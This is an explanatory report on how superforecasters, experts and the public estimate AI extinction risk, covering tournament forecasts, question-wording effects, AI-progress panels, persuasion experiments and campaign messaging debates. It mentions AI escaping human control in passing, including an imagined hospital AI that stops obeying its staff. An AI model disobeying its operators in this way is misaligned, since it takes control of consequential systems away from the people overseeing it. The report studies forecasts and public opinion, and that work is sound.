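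Paying people for accuracy is simple when the outcome will be known soon. The Institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score when they state what they believe. One common rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.09 for saying 10% (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²), compared with 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.13 for saying 30%.

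A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate anyone, and it could not be paid after an extinction. The Institute therefore also asked participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say about the long-run risks, and rewarded accurate predictions. In an earlier test with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers to short-run questions were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. However, the tournament's best-known figures are participants' own beliefs about the risks, which were not rewarded.

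### What the groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts. The AI figures for experts come from AI experts, and the nuclear figure comes from nuclear experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Humans go extinct for any reason | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2% | 12% |
| A catastrophe happens for any reason | 9% | 20% |
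| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids or other natural events cause human extinction | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States. Their median was 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. College graduates who answer online surveys do not represent the whole public, but they knew less about AI than the experts and had less practice at forecasting than the superforecasters. Their median for extinction caused by AI was still about five times the superforecasters', so ignorance alone can't explain why people give low numbers.

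Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probabilities for extinction from natural causes, so the experts did not simply give higher numbers for everything. The two groups probably agreed because geologists and astronomers have long records of asteroid impacts and other natural disasters. There is no such record for AI, so forecasters had to rely more on argument.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do than about the consequences. Experts expected an AI system that met a long list of demanding criteria by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

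Participants who worried less about AI also had more faith in people. They thought researchers would find ways to give AI human values, and that governments or companies would refuse to use systems that were too risky. Most of these doubters accepted that very capable AI was coming but rejected a later step in the five-step argument for existential risk. If Dana's doubt comes from watching a chatbot miscount letters, it is different from theirs.

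Participants who thought AI was dangerous also tended to give high estimates of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war. They may have believed that the world is fragile and recovers badly from any shock, which would reasonably support all three estimates, or they may just have been pessimists. Karger told 80,000 Hours that it was not possible to tell from the data which explanation was right.

### Why argument changed so little

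Before the discussions, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Karger gave this change little weight because team members influence one another and outside news may also have affected them. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

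Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Neither side gave the other a reason to change its forecast. Forecasts did sometimes change when someone pointed out a fact that another person had overlooked.

The format may also have been at fault. Participants typed comments on a website and never had to talk to each other. One wrote under the Institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details and had only their notes. Another suspected that the teams had encouraged tribal stubbornness. By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people who knew most about a subject were no longer there to argue about it.

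Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation for why participants still disagreed after four months of sharing evidence, which should have brought ideal reasoners closer together. They suggest that people tend to look for evidence that confirms their existing views, and can do so more freely when no result will ever show they were wrong. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

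That evidence concerns people who believe in the risk, but the mechanism should also apply to doubters, since a superforecaster who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million will not be embarrassed by that forecast in 2030 either.

### Whether to trust the lower number

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but they earned it on questions about elections, prices and protests within the next two years or so. Experts understand the technology better, but they may have chosen to study a danger because they already feared it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a major threat.

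Selection may have affected both groups. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If many others stayed away for that reason, the typical superforecaster is even less worried than the median of 0.38% suggests. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both could be too high or too low.

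Participants also predicted each other's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters at this task put extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who can predict what their opponents will say plausibly understand their opponents' arguments, so these results favour the lower estimates.

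There is a simpler explanation, however. Most participants gave fairly low estimates, so anyone who gave a low estimate and assumed that others thought alike would have predicted the others' estimates well, without understanding any of the arguments. Someone who made the same assumption but believed the risk was 30% would have been far off.

### Percentages and odds

The college graduates' 2% may depend on how the question was asked. The Institute later asked the same group again in a different format, and the median estimates were far lower. This time it first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

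| Event by 2100 | First answer | Second answer | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct for any reason | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI causes human extinction | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that accepted the second estimate would worry less about AI than about bee stings, but it would treat AI as an emergency if it accepted the first.

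Someone who thinks extinction from AI is "very unlikely" may never have attached a number to it, so their answer can depend on how the question is asked even when their view of AI stays the same. On a form that asks for a percentage, they might write 1%, which looks very small beside 50%. On a form that mentions unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning or becoming president, 1 in 100 looks enormous, so they might write 1 in 20 million.

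Well-informed people can have the same trouble. Karger mentioned a podcast on which a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. As he remembered it, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%. That is five times the forecast of the tournament's AI experts and about 40 times that of its superforecasters.

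The second answers are not necessarily closer to what people believe. When the Institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that the risk was as unlikely as any event they could be shown, in which case 1 in 30 million is no more a considered estimate than 2%.

The Institute also changed the examples and the format at the same time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". If so, a person who wants to express slight worry has to choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. This could explain part of the 600,000-fold drop, but hardly all of it, so the examples probably mattered more. A reader of the Institute's announcement proposed a test in which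 one group would see rare events written as percentages and another would see only fairly common events written as odds.

Examples can make people more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, and he said the right figure was about 1 in 50,000. The example helped because lightning was a relevant comparison for stings. It is much less help in estimating the risk from AI, because there is no data on how often AI has ended a civilisation.

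Pollsters can therefore truthfully report only what people answered on a particular form, not that the public believes the chance of extinction from AI is 2%, 5% or one in 30 million. The same caution applies to the probabilities that Coleman and colleagues collected from American and Chinese participants, and to any argument that uses the tiny odds to claim the public has rejected the risk.

The comparison between groups is also less reliable than it looked. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities and may write 0.1% where an equally doubtful graduate writes 1%. When Karger gave his interview, nobody had asked the superforecasters or experts the second version of the question. An Institute employee, speaking personally, expected it to affect them less than the public, because experts had already thought about their numbers and superforecasters are more used to working with odds.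 That is plausible, but the effect could still be large. If the second version lowered the superforecasters' estimate only a hundredfold, it would fall from 0.38% to 0.0038%, about the same as their estimate for asteroids and other natural causes.

Waiting to see what happens will not show who was right, because the squared-error rule barely distinguishes between very low forecasts. If nothing happens, a forecaster who said 1% receives a penalty of 0.0001, and one who said one in a million receives almost none. It would take a great many such forecasts to tell the two apart. Karger proposes testing different ways of asking on risks with known answers, such as deaths from falling fridges, to find which produces the most accurate estimates. In 2024 his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of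 asking work better than others. A year later, the Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

### How soon AI will do a day's work

Forecasts about the pace of AI are easier to check, and the public expects slower progress than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

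Several questions concerned the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research group METR, defines as the length of task that an AI is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take, and METR estimates the time horizon from more than a hundred software tasks. When the round began, the best AI had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. Panellists predicted the figure for the end of 2026 and the year it would reach eight hours, a full working day.

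| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | Almost 3 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | More than 7 years |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that each group meant the middle of the year it named. The time horizon has to double about 1.4 times to get from 3 hours to 8. The public's medians imply that this will take ten and a half years, or more than seven years per doubling.

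All three groups expected the time horizon to at least double in the eight months to the end of 2026. They then expected progress to slow, and the public expected the largest slowdown. Underestimating exponential growth would produce this pattern, although the superforecasters and experts may have had particular obstacles in mind. The two medians in each row can also come from different people, so it's possible that no member of the public held such an odd pair of beliefs.

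The short-term forecasts were soon out of date. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, longer than the public had expected for the end of the year.

METR may find it hard to say exactly when an AI reaches a time horizon of eight hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR acknowledged that its revised collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, which makes those models' abilities harder to measure. METR was working on harder tasks. The measure also covers only software, so a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could do a day of Dana's nursing, or of any other job in which success is hard to check.

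### Growing expectations

The panel also asked how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. The Institute first asked this question in the summer of 2025 and asked it again nine months later.

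| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are averages, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The superforecasters changed most as a group. Their most common choice for the likeliest outcome was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.64.

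Superforecasters may have changed their forecasts more because they follow AI news more closely, or because they have trained themselves to revise their forecasts. Their forecasts also started below the experts', which left more room to rise. In the 2022 tournament, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. By spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did, though the questions and many of the people were different.

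Of the three groups, the public expected the least from AI and was also the least hopeful about it, which fits what Tully and colleagues found. In the same round, 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public was also much less likely than either group to think that AI would make people better at solving problems.

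### A disputed question about 2030

At least one of the panel's figures has not held up under criticism. In the first round, the Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. It initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer.

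*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 essay, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. People who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view. Seeing three descriptions of progress might also have led respondents to expect more progress, just as a list of rare events led the college graduates to give tiny odds.

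One of the Institute report's authors replied that the "slow" scenario was meant to include anything slower than its description, and that panellists could understand this. The Institute kept the number of scenarios small to avoid tiring people, and other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The reply answers the objection that doubters had no suitable option, but not the objection that the descriptions influenced them, which only an experiment with different descriptions could settle.

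The essay's other objection was about what the forecasts measured. The Institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. This is like asking what share of the vote a candidate will get instead of how likely the candidate is to win. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that progress will be rapid. She expects 60% of the panel to call it rapid if it is, and 10% to call it rapid if it is not. Her best prediction of the vote for rapid progress is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%, well below the 90% probability she gives it.

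The Institute accepted this point and had changed its report by 2 December 2025. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say progress was rapid. The correction does not affect the forecasts of time horizons, because the Institute asked for those directly.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for 38 of the first questions to be answered from the 2022 tournament, including four about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would score on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts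 (QuALITY).

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, though not well. The questions were closely related, since language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and this affected every row of the table. The results are therefore weaker evidence in the experts' favour than they would be if the questions were independent. In that case they would count heavily for the experts, because multiplying the experts' four probabilities gives a number about 65 times larger than multiplying the superforecasters'.

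A forecast about mathematics from the newer panel already looks cautious too. In the panel's second round, in August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median answer was 60%, or about 4% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. AI agents solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year later. The experts did think a solution was likely by 2040, but few can have expected one so soon.

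Although experts were too cautious about the olympiad, both groups in the tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The college graduates did much worse and would have placed near the bottom 3% of tournament participants. Their low accuracy is a reason to give less weight to the public's forecasts of AI progress.

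Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare disasters that did not happen or things that change slowly, so forecasts of no dramatic change did well. Doubters can fairly cite this success, but the no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI questions, and it would score well on questions about catastrophe every year until the first one happened.

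The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Karger had expected something like this, because participants who disagreed about extinction had made similar predictions for the next few years. Their short-run predictions could be similar because a trend that is about to accelerate can look the same at first as one that is about to level off.

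The superforecasters' mistakes about AI still matter for their estimate of extinction, which depended partly on when they expected powerful AI to arrive. When the Institute asked them to assume that AI as capable as people would exist by 2070, their median estimate more than quadrupled, to about 1%. Correcting their view of how fast AI will advance would therefore close only part of the gap with the experts. The rest depends on whether people will keep such systems under control, which none of the 38 questions tested.

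One of the questions to be settled in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

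## Experiments that try to change people's minds

In the 2022 tournament, months of argument hardly changed the forecasts of experts and superforecasters. Many of them, unlike most people, had already thought hard about the risks. Researchers have therefore tested how ordinary people respond to a few headlines, a video or a talk about AI and human extinction.

The more reliable experiments randomly assign people to read different texts. The groups should be alike beforehand, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the texts. Other studies ask the same people a question before and after they read something. Their answers may change because of what they read, because they have had time to think, or because they have guessed what the researchers want to hear.

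### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Many critics also fear that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people. One group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality. They ran the experiment on 3,000 Americans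 in February 2024, on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and on 4,800 Americans in June.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the June rise was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

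The same headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In February, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of present harms too. The only result clearly in the direction critics predicted came in May, when readers of the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June sample showed no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. The May result is therefore probably noise, although the paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence supports.

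In June, people in all four groups thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiment is evidence against the claim that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it does not address a separate objection about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns four of them to study runaway AI has only six left to check hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the result leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Blake Richards's worry about politicians is also about institutions. Participants rated each harm separately, so they never had to choose between them,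 as a government with a fixed budget must.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

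Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much people had heard about the risk before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
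|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People also became more confident in their estimates. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Average confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had heard only a little. Overall agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, since it was already at 93%, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

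The table shows that newcomers gave about the same estimates as everyone else before the talk. Afterwards, they tended to give higher estimates than the people who knew more, so they were not just catching up. They may have learned something that the others had already taken into account, or they may have been less able to spot weak points in the argument. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, which could also explain part of the pattern, because someone whom the talk had just impressed might well conclude that they had known little before.

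The audience had also chosen to come, so the shift is weak evidence of how Dana would react. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed with the statement about priority, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from Soares's argument and how much from spending an hour thinking about extinction. The poll was anonymous, so people had less reason to say what Soares wanted to hear. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the 89 who answered both would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. A better test would take people who wanted to attend and randomly assign them to hear either Soares or a well-informed critic.

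### Articles, videos and single arguments

The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns to make the public aware of existential risks. In December 2022 it showed real news articles and videos about AI and extinction to 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 in each of ten surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

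The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a second round with 350 Americans in April 2023. Participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10 and said whether they trusted the outlet.

| News item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern | Share who trusted the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
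| CNN | 9 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNBC | 9 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| The Economist | 8 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| Fox News video | 8 points | 0.7 | 62% |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 4 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| Fox News article | 4 points | 0.9 | 55% |

The Observatory suggests that items from trusted outlets are better at changing people's minds. The figures for concern fit this, but the two Time articles raised people's estimates by different amounts, 11 points and 4 points. The items also differed in length, content and speaker, and only 50 people saw each. To find out whether the source matters, researchers would have to show everyone the same text and vary only the outlet or speaker named.

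Neither round had a control group, and the participants came from Prolific, whose users one commenter described as unusually liberal and educated. The Observatory did not check how long the changes lasted. It cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, the first round's 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points.

Short arguments seem to change people's minds much less. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* is a 2024 AI Impacts poll that its organisers call "small and scrappy". American participants each read one of eleven brief texts, and estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after reading it. Afterwards, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

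One of the eleven texts was a decoy. It was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments, and two of the real arguments did less than the decoy to raise estimates. Some answers were probably close to random, so any small shift in a study without a decoy may be noise.

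The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it often. A reader of the poll offered a good explanation. The text said experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, but participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who already believes the risk is 24% should be reassured to learn that experts say 5%. Warnings from the heads of AI companies also failed to convince many conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

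In an earlier round of the poll, the organisers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate while only seven raised it. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still became more worried, but Soares was on stage to answer them.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 718 Americans texts that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in mechanical ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured, including whether people might lose control of AI, although critics suspect that human terms make people overestimate AI and fear it.

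Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. They also had less faith in safety testing, but some of that drop may have occurred because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. Frightening texts can apparently make people think worse of AI without clearly convincing them of the particular danger described.

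### Making a distant risk concrete

Some advocates think people ignore extinction because they cannot connect it to their own lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested a way to help people make that connection, though for other risks. Their program asks about a person's circumstances, works out how an event would affect that person, and helps them write a story about it. In one experiment, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In another, they imagined that hackers had disabled satellites that everyday life depended on.

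The researchers randomly assigned 1,007 people in the first experiment and 894 in the second to write such a story, read a professionally written one on the same issue, or use the program to write about something unrelated. Compared with reading, writing made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. This means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of readers did.

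The effect on support for policies was less consistent. Compared with reading, support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but 0.16 for science funding. Compared with unrelated writing, support for science funding rose by 0.10, which could be due to chance. People who knew less about science funding changed more, as newcomers did at Harvard.

The readers and writers also saw different stories. The science-funding readers, for instance, read about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so the content may have mattered as well as the personal detail. Extinction may be harder to personalise than a missed appointment. Dana could write about a night when the AI that manages her hospital's medicines stops obeying the staff, but that story would describe an accident she survives, and it might make her worry about hospital software rather than human extinction.

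### Whether to name extinction

Campaigners who worry that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to lead with that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues advise them to talk about jobs, children and relationships instead, and attribute the public's lack of response to extinction to psychological barriers. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

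The ranking is good evidence that people prefer the other messages to those about extinction when they can compare them. It is weaker evidence that extinction messages fail, because some message must rank last even if they all work. For example, extinction messages could still rank last if each would get 11% of readers to sign a petition and each jobs message would get 12%. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's views or behaviour changed.

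Their strategy also depends on turning anger about everyday harms into general rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, that would reduce catastrophic risks too. They hope this will happen but admit that the anger might produce only age limits for chatbots. Their focus groups gave another reason for caution, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

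Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, makes a similar case for a broad coalition. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns about extinction, told the magazine that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". A protest outside Anthropic's office that March, where many signs were about superintelligence, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Nobody held a comparable protest about jobs that day, so we can't tell from the turnout whether a message about jobs would have drawn more people. The article also cites polling by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, so the article adds little independent evidence.

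Others think leading with everyday harms hides the main claim. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* recommends saying outright that the race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky", and objects to people who retreat to saying only that a very small chance of disaster deserves attention. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns could end up dropping the issue of extinction, and he would prefer not to build a mass movement at all. A campaign that wins retraining for office workers has done nothing to keep a powerful AI under control. It may also lose trust if its supporters later learn that its leaders were mainly worried about something else.

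*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the result from Hoes and Gilardi to argue that the two kinds of concern do not compete. That weakens one reason for keeping quiet about extinction, but it does not show that naming extinction wins more support than naming jobs. People who favor talking openly about extinction can also point to Yudkowsky's article in Time, where he wrote that everyone on Earth would die if someone built too powerful an AI under present conditions. Of the seven items in the Observatory's second round, the article raised estimates most, although Trippenbach and colleagues would expect people to dismiss such a stark message. However, only 50 participants read it, and they were paid to do so.

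Nobody has yet reported an experiment that would test the disagreement between Sherman and Leicht. Researchers would randomly show people a message about jobs, a message about extinction, both or neither, and then ask everyone about the same policies, such as a law that lets the government block the release of an unsafe model. If the jobs message raised support for that law, it would support Sherman's hope that concern about jobs can lead people to back policies against extinction risk. If it raised support only for retraining, Leicht's worry would look justified.

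### Belief, policy and action

A change in someone's beliefs may not change the policies they support or what they do, though people on both sides often treat these as the same thing. Dana could raise her estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 1% to 10% and still oppose a pause in AI development because she thinks China would ignore it. She could support a pause and never write to a politician. Or she could sign a petition because a friend asked her to, without changing her estimate.

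The Observatory's second round measured both beliefs and support for a pause in AI training. After reading or watching an item, the share who wanted AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35% (Existential Risk Observatory). Participants who saw one of the Fox News items gave higher estimates of extinction risk afterwards, but fewer of them supported a pause by the laboratories. People also said they would be more likely to vote in a hypothetical referendum on a pause, by as much as 1.5 points out of 10, but answering took no effort.

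Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their outcomes, but the main text of their article reports results only for beliefs. The best evidence about action comes from other political causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

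The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinion of a petition, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between a conversation's effect on opinion and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a weak one.

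Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. If the same is true of AI risk, a clear explanation of the argument might change Dana's mind without getting her to do anything. A campaign that wanted signatures would do better to ask the many Americans who already tell pollsters they are worried.

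## How opinion has moved as AI has advanced

A persuasion experiment lasts minutes or hours, but Dana has been hearing about AI for years. In that time, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans some of the same questions, while AI has gone from writing clumsy paragraphs to solving famous problems in mathematics. Repeating a question makes it easier to compare answers from different years than if the questions had changed. The answers also provide a test of several people's predictions about how the public would react.

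### Waiting for a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event would ever make it socially safe to act alarmed about advanced AI. He started from Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, in which most groups of students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish and mistook that fear for doubt that there was a fire. He points out that people leave a building when a fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. If people stayed in their seats because the evidence was weak, they should be even slower to leave for an alarm. He thinks an alarm works because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

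He gave several reasons why no advance in AI would have this effect. People often think a breakthrough is far away even shortly before they make it themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Researchers also judge how far away advanced AI is by how hard their work feels, and it will always feel hard because experts are hired to work on difficult problems.

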